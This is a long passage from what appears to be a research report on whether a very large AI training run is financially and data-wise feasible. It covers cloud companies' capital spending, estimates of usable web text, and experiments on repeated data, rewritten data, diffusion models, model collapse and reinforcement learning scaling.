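The large cloud companies that build most AI data centers have been paying for them largely out of their own cash flow, but their spending may soon exceed it. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70 percent a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, was growing about 23 percent. If both trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

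The date is extrapolated from results up to March, and different starting points for the trend shift it a quarter earlier or later. The companies also differ widely. Oracle had already crossed the line, while Microsoft would not cross it until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital expenditure in the year to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow had risen 30 percent.

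Companies in this position can borrow, sell shares or lease equipment. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder, and Amazon has sold bonds. All five companies remain profitable. The target run would also be a modest part of their plans, since a $200 billion cluster would be a little over a quarter of the roughly $730 billion in AI capital expenditure that analysts expected for 2026 alone.

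Profits can exceed cash flow because companies spread an asset's cost over the years it remains useful, a practice called depreciation. How long AI chips remain useful is uncertain. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $7 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. With a three-year life, six months on the target run's cluster would cost about $34 billion instead of $22 billion, and the chips securing lenders' loans would be worth less than the lenders had assumed.

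Smaller cloud companies are already under strain. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports that CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026, and that its shares had fallen by a third since January. The net debt of IREN, a smaller competitor, rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion, and its shares fell 42 percent in a month. CoreWeave's chief executive said the company would expand only if the cost was acceptable.

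Anthropic has much more cash but has also committed about $895 billion, almost all of it for computing power, equipment leases and data centers. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, roughly what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Much of the rest may be hard to avoid paying. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that about 80 percent of an earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

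A shortfall in a developer's revenue would also hurt the companies that might rescue it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. Google has also promised to cover part of the rent on Anthropic's data centers if the company that leases them stops paying. These arrangements make loans cheaper while Anthropic's revenue grows. If that revenue fell short, Google and Amazon would lose a customer and part of their investment, and Google would have to pay the rent it guaranteed at the same time.

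In November 2026, Sam Altman warned that chipmakers may be making a related mistake. He said several are planning production on the assumption that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others will each buy huge volumes, even though those buyers are limited by how fast they can open data centers. If several chipmakers are counting on the same orders, some will be left with chips they can't sell. Altman still expects demand for compute to grow over the long term and said it exceeds supply for now.

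A glut would at first make the target run cheaper. It could later endanger the run if chipmakers lost money and stopped expanding, as memory companies did in 2023.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their capacity was growing faster than the total. Once they use most of it, continuing to quadruple their compute every year would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

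The target run could still go ahead without such growth. If OpenAI's compute budget stayed at $50 billion a year and chips kept improving, the run's chip time in 2030 would take 20 to 56 percent of one year's budget, compared with 1 to 2 percent for Astra. OpenAI would have to take that chip time from experiments and paying customers, and if investors had pulled back, it would depend on those customers for most of its money.

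## Surveys of how much training data exists

The target run would need 660 trillion to 2,300 trillion tokens, depending on the model's design. The public web holds roughly 100 trillion tokens of text good enough to train on, and it grows by at most about 10 percent a year. Developers would have to make up the difference by reusing text, adding images and video, generating new data or getting access to private data.

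### How researchers estimate the text on the web

In the 2024 version of their study, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text search engines can reach from three quantities:

tokens = web pages × bytes of text per page / bytes per token

The number of pages is the least certain of the three. The researchers used Google's index as a stand-in for the searchable web and estimated its size from search results. They measured how often certain words appear in a large sample of cleaned web pages. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google returns 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. They did this for 100 words and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

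An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. These central values give a total of about 440 trillion tokens. The published median, which accounts for the uncertainty in each input, is 510 trillion, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Some of that uncertainty comes from Google's result counts. The researchers got them through Google's interface for programmers, but the ordinary search page shows about half as many results for the same words. The estimate may also be biased toward English. About 45 percent of the pages in the researchers' sample of the web are in English, but according to another survey, English makes up only 20 percent of online content. If the second figure is right, the total could be 2.25 times as large.

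The page sizes come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of the web and the starting point for most open training datasets. It holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). But its crawler collects many pages more than once. When Villalobos and colleagues examined the archive, it had more than 250 billion pages but only 75 billion distinct addresses. At 1,750 tokens per page, those addresses hold about 130 trillion tokens.

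Much of this text is still spam, boilerplate or copies of other pages. The makers of FineWeb, a well-known open dataset, discarded about 85 percent of the tokens they started with, according to Epoch AI. Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text is usable. In one experiment they cite, researchers got the best model by keeping a tenth of the raw text.

### Why published totals differ thirtyfold

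If a fifth of the searchable web is usable, about 100 trillion tokens remain. Villalobos and colleagues' headline estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It is higher because it allows for training on the same text several times, which roughly triples the count. Adding a further allowance for repetition when comparing this estimate with a training run's needs would therefore count repetition twice.

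| Figure in circulation | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100 to 130 trillion tokens | All text in Common Crawl, with each address counted once |
| 300 trillion | Usable text on the searchable web, counted about three times to allow for repetition |
| 500 trillion | All text on the searchable web, before quality filtering |
| 3,000 trillion | All text that people have put online, including private data |

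The summary of Epoch AI's 2024 analysis gives the third figure as 500 trillion words, but the calculations in the same analysis use tokens.

The largest estimate, 3,100 trillion tokens, comes from a different method. Villalobos and colleagues used statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They then scaled that amount to the number of internet users in each earlier year and added up the years. They treat the total as an upper bound on the searchable web.

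Waiting for people to publish more text will not add much training data. Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, possibly because old pages disappear nearly as fast as new ones arrive. Epoch AI expected the stock of public text to grow about 7 percent a year, while the training sets of leading language models have grown 2.7x a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*.

### How many tokens each run needs

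The compute formula gives a run's data needs once the ratio of tokens to active parameters is fixed:

tokens = √(tokens per active parameter × training compute / 6)

| Tokens per active parameter | Starting run | Target run | Target run's need compared with 100 trillion usable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (dense) | 66 trillion | 660 trillion | 6.6 times |
| 120 (sparse) | 160 trillion | 1,600 trillion | 16 times |
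| 240 (very sparse) | 230 trillion | 2,300 trillion | 23 times |

At either sparse ratio, the starting run already needs more than all the usable public text. If developers trained their 2026 models at either ratio, they must have reused text or added other data.

Sparse models need more text because each parameter learns from only some of it. If a model uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, the average parameter learns from roughly an eighth of the text. For a fixed budget, the best sparse model therefore trains on more tokens and has fewer active parameters than the best dense model.

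Experiments from January 2025 suggest that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is three times the dense ratio when a model uses an eighth of its parameters, and six times when it uses a thirtieth. Meta's Llama 3 research put the dense ratio at about 40, twice the classic figure. Multiplying 40 by three and six gives the 120 and 240 in the table. A dense target run at 40 would need about 930 trillion tokens. Sparse models need more data per parameter, but they reach the same quality with a third to a sixth of the compute.

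Sparsity therefore makes a run cheaper but exhausts the data sooner. With 500 trillion tokens, each used once, a developer could train a dense model at 20 tokens per parameter using 7.5×10^28 FLOP, a little over half the target run. At 120 tokens per parameter, the same text would support only 1.25×10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the target. Epoch AI made a similar point in 2024 but left sparse models out of its forecast because researchers did not understand well how such models scale.

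### A forecast of the shortfall to 2031

The outside forecaster whose estimate this report uses for the starting run has also projected data needs through 2031. The 2026 forecast assumes a supply of 200 trillion tokens of unique data, perhaps half of it text, which is consistent with the 100 trillion tokens of usable text above. At 240 tokens per parameter, a run of 2×10^28 FLOP in 2028 would need 900 trillion tokens, or 4.5 times the supply. A run of 2.2×10^29 FLOP in 2031 would need 3,000 trillion tokens, or 15 times the supply.

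The forecaster doesn't expect this to stop the runs. Developers would split the shortfall evenly between repeating the data and making the model larger than would otherwise be ideal. The 2031 model would have about four times the otherwise ideal number of active parameters and be trained on the data about four times.

By the same rule, a very sparse target run would face an 11-fold shortfall. Its model would have 32 trillion active parameters instead of 9.5 trillion, and would go through the 200 trillion tokens about 3.4 times. That makes about 680 trillion tokens in total, almost the same as the dense run at 20 tokens per parameter. The run would probably lose some of the benefit of sparsity.

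One critic of the forecast disputed its ratios, preferring a newer scaling formula called Farseer, in which the best ratio rises as compute grows. That would make the shortfall worse. The forecaster expected the ratio to stay roughly stable and noted that Farseer's experiments used at most 3×10^21 FLOP, about 40 million times less than the target run. The forecaster's own ratios also rest on long extrapolations.

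Developers could also choose less sparse models. Both sides accepted that high sparsity becomes less attractive when data is scarce. Training on 120 tokens per active parameter would reduce the target run's shortfall from 11-fold to eightfold. The critic added that nobody outside the leading companies knows how much data they hold, and that this could include large amounts of images, video and code from their users. Additional code would help less than the same number of tokens of ordinary text, because each token of code appears to reduce prediction error only about half as much.

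### The largest training sets developers have disclosed

The companies behind the largest training runs don't disclose how much data they used, so the best public figures come mostly from Meta and Chinese developers.

| Model | Release | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Google | March 2025 | 14 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout, Meta | April 2025 | About 40 trillion |
| Qwen3, Alibaba | 2025 | 36 trillion |
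| Kimi K2, Moonshot | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot | January 2026 | A further 15 trillion on top of K2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |

The first three figures are developers' statements collected in the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*. The tracker lists only 22 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Maverick, which is larger than Scout, while the newsletter Import AI (2025) gives 30 trillion for Llama 4 as a whole. Moonshot reported the Kimi K2 figure in *Kimi K2* (2025), and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the extra data for K2.5 included other media as well as text. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives the figure for V4-Pro.

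The dense target run would need more than 16 times as many tokens as the largest of these sets. But the models in the table used far less compute than the starting run. DeepSeek lists 49 billion active parameters for V4-Pro, so its pretraining took about 10^25 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the starting run. The table shows how much data a developer can assemble for a modest run, and the leading companies may have collected far more.

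DeepSeek also trained V4-Pro on about 670 tokens per active parameter, nearly three times the highest ratio considered above. A target run at that ratio would need 3,800 trillion tokens. As data ran short, developers would have to train larger models on fewer tokens with the same compute and give up some of the savings from serving small models.

Open datasets are approaching the same size. Essential-Web, released in June 2025, has 24 trillion tokens, and Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) have assembled 30 trillion in almost 200 languages. Both draw on web crawls and probably overlap heavily, so adding their token counts would overstate the supply.

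### What images, video and audio could add

To compare other media with text, researchers have to choose how many text tokens to count for each image. Epoch AI chose 22 in 2024. It started from an efficient encoder that represents an image with 32 symbols, then reduced the count because the encoder's vocabulary is about 70 percent smaller than a typical text vocabulary. It used the same value for a second of video.

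Epoch AI estimated that there are about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, they would add 440 trillion tokens to the 500 trillion of unfiltered text. Epoch AI's range for this conversion rate is 2 to 290 tokens, which would make the addition 40 trillion to 5,800 trillion tokens.

The counts are uncertain too. The figure for images is based on how many photographs people take, most of which probably never appear on a public website. For video, Villalobos and colleagues estimated 1,350 trillion tokens by reasoning that YouTube, with 7 percent of internet traffic, might have 7 percent of all video. Epoch AI took the same 7 percent as a sign that YouTube holds most of the video on the internet, and estimated about 220 trillion.

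Epoch AI wrote that images and video would allow training runs ten times larger than text alone. Runs that size would need about three times the data, but by Epoch AI's central figures, adding images and video increases the total 1.9-fold, enough for about 3.5 times the compute.

Audio would add less. Epoch AI estimated that there are 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds of public audio that doesn't duplicate other sources, worth 50 to 100 trillion tokens if a model learns from the sound itself. Transcribing the speech would yield only 1.5 to 3 trillion tokens, at about three tokens a second. Epoch AI put the distinct content of genetic databases at tens of trillions of tokens, much less than their raw size, because most of their sequences are nearly identical.

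Epoch AI forecast that all these sources, after filtering and repetition, would provide the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. A dense target run would need a number of tokens near the bottom of that range, and a sparse one would still be well inside it. The top of the range combines several generous assumptions, including 100 tokens per image, a doubling of the stock by 2030 and ten passes through the data.

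None of this shows that a model would learn as much from a video as from the equivalent amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which training on an even mix of text and another medium helped with both, and Epoch AI cites similar results for speech. But Epoch AI also said there was little research on such transfer between media, and in 2025 it noted that models still did worse on questions about images than on harder questions about text.

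Developers have good reason to include images and video anyway, since customers want models that can read a screen or hold a conversation. Images made up 10 to 40 percent of the training data in the models Epoch AI surveyed. At 40 percent, a dataset with 100 trillion tokens of text would also have 67 trillion tokens of images. That would help, but it is far less than the target run needs. To use a much larger share of images and video, developers would need evidence that the extra data improves the skills they care about.

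### Which data developers can legally and technically use

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, found in 2024 that within a year such requests had restricted about 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and 28 percent of the text from its most important sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Blocking doesn't remove copies that developers already have, so it mainly affects new pages and new competitors.

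Copyright affects more of the existing stock, and American courts ruled differently on AI training in 2025. In February a federal court ruled against Ross Intelligence for using Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. In June a judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, a legal exception for some unlicensed copying, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. The same week, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta but warned that training without permission would often be illegal if authors could show it harmed the market for their work.

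Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In a sample that Villalobos and colleagues examined, books average about 140,000 tokens, so the settlement covered about 70 billion tokens, or 0.01 percent of what the dense target run needs. At the same price per token, data for the whole run would cost $14 trillion. The payment was for piracy and isn't a normal license fee, but developers can pay such prices only for a small amount of especially valuable text.

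AI companies pay for some of their training data. Amazon reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, and OpenAI had earlier signed deals with publishers including The Atlantic and Vox Media. DeepSeek says its two main sources of pretraining data are the public internet and data licensed from other companies.

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that copyright was unlikely to reduce the total volume of data much, because individual authors can rarely prove that a developer used their work or afford to sue. It expected a larger effect on books and news, which are among the best sources. A rule requiring permission for all data would be far more restrictive. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest open collection of text that is out of copyright or permissively licensed, with about 2 trillion tokens. The dense target run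 would need 330 times as many.

### Private messages and posts

Most of the 3,000 trillion tokens in the largest estimate are on closed platforms or in private messages. Villalobos and colleagues estimated Facebook's posts and comments at about 100 trillion tokens. To estimate the total for all closed platforms, they divided the amount of text on a single platform by that platform's share of web traffic. The results ranged from 140 trillion tokens, based on Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, based on Facebook. Their average was 760 trillion, which they consider accurate only to within a factor of ten.

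Messaging apps may hold even more. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, from which the researchers estimated 165 trillion tokens a year and over 1,000 trillion in total. They inverted the word-to-token conversion, so the yearly figure should be about 260 trillion by their own inputs. Email could add several hundred trillion tokens.

Very little of this is realistically available for one training run. The data belongs to competing companies, and using it would seriously violate the privacy of people who never expected their words to be used to train an AI model. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that even Meta can't read them. Short messages may also be less useful for training than web pages. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that even using all the text on closed platforms and in messaging apps would postpone a shortage by only about a year and a half at the rate training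 sets were growing.

Hiring people to write new text would be too slow. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They would need more than seven years to write enough for the dense target run.

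## Experiments on repeated data, generated data and reinforcement learning

The dense version of the target run would need 660 trillion tokens, but the web has about 100 trillion tokens of usable text. Controlled experiments suggest that developers could close much of this gap by training on the same text several times and having a model rewrite it. The gap would be harder to close for sparse models, which need 16 to 23 times the available text. The experiments used models thousands of times smaller than the one in the target run, and their results conflict on whether repeated text loses its value faster as models grow.

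### Four passes over the same text

The common rule that a model can go through its training text about four times with little loss in performance comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens including repeats. One 8.7-billion-parameter model went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its prediction error was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

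Further passes help less and less. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for how many fresh tokens a repeated dataset is worth:

effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. The constant 15, estimated from the paper's training runs, sets how quickly repeats lose value. The second pass is worth 97 percent as much as the same amount of new text, the fourth 85 percent and the sixteenth 38 percent. Even with unlimited passes, the total can't exceed 16 times the unique text.

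Four passes over 300 trillion unique tokens would be equivalent to about 1,100 trillion fresh tokens, and 16 passes to about 3,100 trillion. But the published estimate of 300 trillion already allows for repetition, so a developer would need a lot of images, video or private data to have that many unique tokens. The table applies the formula to 300 trillion unique tokens and to the 100 trillion tokens of usable text.

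| Target run | Tokens processed | Worth with 300 trillion unique tokens | Worth with 100 trillion unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 660 trillion | 650 trillion | 570 trillion |
| Sparse | 1,600 trillion | 1,430 trillion | 1,050 trillion |
| Very sparse | 2,300 trillion | 1,910 trillion | 1,250 trillion |

By this formula, 6.6 passes over 100 trillion tokens would give the dense run 86 percent of the data it needs. The very sparse run would make 23 passes and get only about 55 percent.

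Computer code can also extend the supply of training text. In the same study, adding Python code had about the same effect as doubling the amount of text, even on tests of ordinary language.

### When another pass does harm

The formula wrongly assumes that an extra pass never makes a model worse. Some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models, including ones that made 44 passes, got worse partway through training because they overfitted, and the formula underestimates their final error.

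Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat overfitting as a separate cost. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, making up to 16 passes. In the simplest version of their formula, repetition adds this much to the prediction error:

added error = P × R × N/U

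N is the number of parameters and P is a constant that depends on the training method. Doubling the model's size doubles the harm from each extra pass over the same text. For 500 million unique tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP, their full formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, while the 2023 formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes. They trained both models, and the larger one had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller.

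That result may matter less for very large models than it seems to, because a bigger run would also have more text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, separated the effect of model size from that of the amount of unique text. When every model trained on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of passes hardly changed.

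The dense target run would have about three unique tokens per parameter, the same ratio as a 330-million-parameter model with a billion unique tokens. Interpolating between Chai and Xiong's two results gives about nine as the best number of passes at that ratio, more than the 6.6 the run would make.

They also estimated when the average repeated token is worth half as much as a fresh one:

critical number of passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

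At 20 tokens per parameter, this comes to 5.5 passes. After 6.6 passes, the average repeated token would therefore be worth slightly less than half a fresh one, compared with 83 percent of one under the 2023 formula. The dense run's 660 trillion tokens would then be worth somewhat less than 380 trillion fresh tokens.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are much more pessimistic. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, and found that the most repetition can add falls as models grow. By their estimate, four passes remain a good choice only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on roughly the compute-optimal amount of text. If their formula held for the dense target run, repeating 100 trillion tokens any number of times would add the equivalent of only about 10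 trillion fresh tokens.

This means extending the formula to a model 55,000 times larger than any Qin and colleagues trained, so the exact number deserves little weight. Their method may also be unreliable, because they calculated the value of repeated text from a fitted curve, which Chai and Xiong found greatly magnifies small errors. When Chai and Xiong compared repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text, the value of a repeat depended little on model size. These direct measurements are better evidence, although they cover only models with 23 million to 361 million parameters.

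Repeating data may harm sparse models more than dense ones. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, for 96 passes through a billion tokens. It did worse than dense models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Chai and Xiong's formula for the harm from repetition counts all of a model's parameters. For the sparse target run, which has about 104 trillion parameters in total, the formula gives roughly ten times as much added error as for the dense run. Chai and Xiong tested only dense models, but this is another reason to use less sparsity when text is scarce.

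How a developer spreads the repeats also matters. In Chai and Xiong's tests, models learned less when they saw the same section of data several times in a row, or when the repeats were concentrated in fewer documents. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that repeating only part of the training data harmed models with up to 344 million parameters. A developer who repeats the best books and papers dozens of times may therefore do worse than one who repeats everything a few times.

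### Training methods for scarce data

Most of these experiments used training methods designed for a single pass through the data. Better methods make repetition more useful, and one of the simplest is stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each update and makes memorization harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay tenfold cut the overfitting constant P by about 70 percent.

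Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. They compared their methods with a baseline that already used the best number of passes over the text. The optimal weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual setting. They also trained ensembles, averaging the predictions of separate models. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as the baseline would have done with 3.75 times as much text. They estimated that unlimited compute would raise this to 5.17 times. The advantage stayed about the same in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

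Using an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process each input. Kim and colleagues therefore generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original data. This technique, called distillation, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

The target run probably wouldn't have enough compute to get most of this gain. Training five 1.4-billion-parameter models, even at eight passes each, takes more than 5,000 times the compute-optimal amount for 200 million tokens. The target run would have only about 43 times the compute-optimal amount for 100 trillion tokens. Stronger weight decay requires almost no extra compute, so it is the part most likely to carry over.

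Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, increased the number of useful passes over the same data by using smaller batches, which make each update noisier and so delay overfitting. With a billion unique tokens, choosing the best batch size raised that number from 8 to 20 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Combining documents into new sequences on every pass, along with changes to how the model handles its embeddings, raised it to 32. For a 153-million-parameter model, the number of useful passes reached 240.

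Small batches make training take longer, because they require more updates and the updates have to happen in sequence. Min estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best result. The best batch size in these experiments was three to five times smaller than the size given by formulas for single-pass training. If the dense target run's 60-million-token batches had to shrink by the same factor, its minimum length would rise from 5.5–20 days to 16–94 days, depending on the delay per layer. That would fit within a nine-month schedule but might exceed a three-month one.

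### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model always predicts the next token, while a diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens that the training software has hidden at random. The software hides different tokens on each pass, so repeated text still gives the model new prediction tasks.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary autoregressive models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the diffusion models did best after 500 passes and the ordinary ones after 50. The constant in the formula for repeated tokens was about 500 for diffusion models, compared with about 15 for ordinary ones, and for diffusion models up to 100 passes were nearly as good as fresh text. Ni and colleagues used more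 text and found a smaller advantage. Their diffusion model with 500 million unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary model with 1.5 billion.

Researchers disagree about whether diffusion itself is responsible. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models can match it with similar noise and weight decay. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to ordinary models helped but didn't close the gap with diffusion models.

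Prabhudesai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which diffusion models also needed up to 16 times as much compute to match ordinary models on fresh text. That would use up a large part of the target run's extra compute. Diffusion looks more useful for specialized subjects with little data than for a general model with 100 trillion tokens.

### Rewriting existing text

Developers can also have a model rewrite text before training on it again. The rewritten version expresses the same facts in different words or another format, such as questions and answers.

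*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the target run's situation. Models with 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters were given 10 percent of the text that compute-optimal training calls for, while the dense target run would have about 15 percent. Yu and Xiong trained a small model to rewrite documents faithfully, and rewarded it for producing text that the larger training run had not yet learned from. Measured by the amount of fresh text needed to get the same results, this was 3.4 to 5.2 times as effective as simple repetition. At the two larger sizes, the models outperformed ones trained on the same amount of unique text.

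Other measured gains are smaller. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*) rewrote each document in a 200-million-token collection up to 32 times to train a 300-million-parameter model. The rewrites were as good as having 1.48 times as much original text, and they expected little benefit from more. Making each document much longer by inserting generated explanations between its parts raised the figure to 1.80.

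Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached a given prediction error five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text. These comparisons measure training speed when web text is plentiful, so they don't show that rewriting would make 100 trillion tokens as useful as 500 trillion.

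The benefit may also shrink as models grow. Kang and colleagues found that generated text helped less when they increased model size than when they increased the amount of data. Qin and colleagues extrapolate that rewriting stops being effective at around 7 billion parameters. But DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, reports that its rewritten data trains models up to 7.7 times faster than open web data, in a comparison that included 8-billion-parameter models. These are the company's own figures, and its baseline was not a fixed supply of text, but they suggest that 7 billion is too low a cutoff.

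Developers already use rewriting on a large scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for a 20-trillion-token dataset. About 6.5 trillion of the generated tokens were rewritten web text. These counts don't show how much worse the model would have been without the generated data.

### Learning from another model, and what generation costs

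Some of the gain in these experiments may come from knowledge that the rewriting model already had. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on only 200 million original tokens, plus rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on trillions. A developer carrying out the target run would have no rewriting model trained on so much more text than the run itself uses. Kim and colleagues argue from further tests that this transfer of knowledge, known as distillation, doesn't explain the whole improvement.

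Experiments with rewriting models of different sizes support them. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested six families of rewriting models, with 135 million to 27 billion parameters. A model trained on text from the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 averaged 15.3 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 14.8 using the 27-billion version and 13.8 using good web text alone. If the gain came mainly from the rewriter's knowledge, the largest version should have done best. The format of the rewritten text made more difference than the rewriter's size, and turning documents into worked math problems helped most.

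Rewriting text with small models takes little compute. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100-hours. At that rate, the 560 trillion additional tokens that the dense target run needs would take 17 million H100-hours, or about 8,000 H100s for 90 days. The training run itself would need 21 million H100s for the same 90 days.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes a collection made entirely of generated text, which took about 6,100 H100-hours to produce. Unsuccessful versions and other development work took almost 10,000 more. Neither figure includes Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which created examples for the smaller generating models. A developer who had to generate the data with a model as large as the one being trained would need far more compute. Generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it, so producing the data would add at least a third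 to the compute required for the run.

A large model could be worth that cost for problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a computer discards the wrong solutions, and the developer trains the next model on the rest. This can produce correct solutions that nobody has put online, whereas rewriting mostly rearranges existing text. Like reinforcement learning, this method needs many problems and reliable ways to check the answers.

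### Model collapse

A model trained only on the output of an earlier model can fail to learn some of what the earlier model learned. Unusual facts and phrasings appear rarely in generated text, and some don't appear at all. The next model can't learn the missing ones from that text, so its own output has even fewer. Yu and Xiong cite experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which models gradually lost the rare parts of the original data over repeated rounds of such training. Researchers call this model collapse.

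Mixing in real text seems to prevent the problem, at least for one round. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million real tokens, had it generate text without a prompt, and then trained a new model of the same size on both the real and the generated text. The new model outperformed the one that had written the text, and its loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best single 300-million-parameter model trained without generated data.

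Kang and colleagues found that models trained on rewritten web text showed no sign of collapse at the scales they tested. But textbook-style material that a model wrote from an outline or keywords led to higher error on many subjects, and mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. A smaller share of textbook-style material worked better than a larger one.

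These tests cover a single round, while developers train new models every year on a web that contains more and more AI text. Developers can limit the risk of collapse by keeping the original documents and basing each generated text on one of them. The 100 trillion tokens of existing text would still be available for the target run, so collapse is more a reason to mix data carefully than a limit on the run's size.

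### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on tasks instead of text. The model writes its own attempts, so it can learn from thousands of different solutions to one math problem. A developer short of text could therefore put more of the target run's compute into reinforcement learning.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what extra compute adds. Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems. They found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

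score = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R0 is the score before training, A is the highest score the run can approach, and C is the compute spent so far. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and correctly predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

The ceiling applies to one model, one method and one set of tasks, so it isn't a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. A larger sparse model matched the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the compute, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

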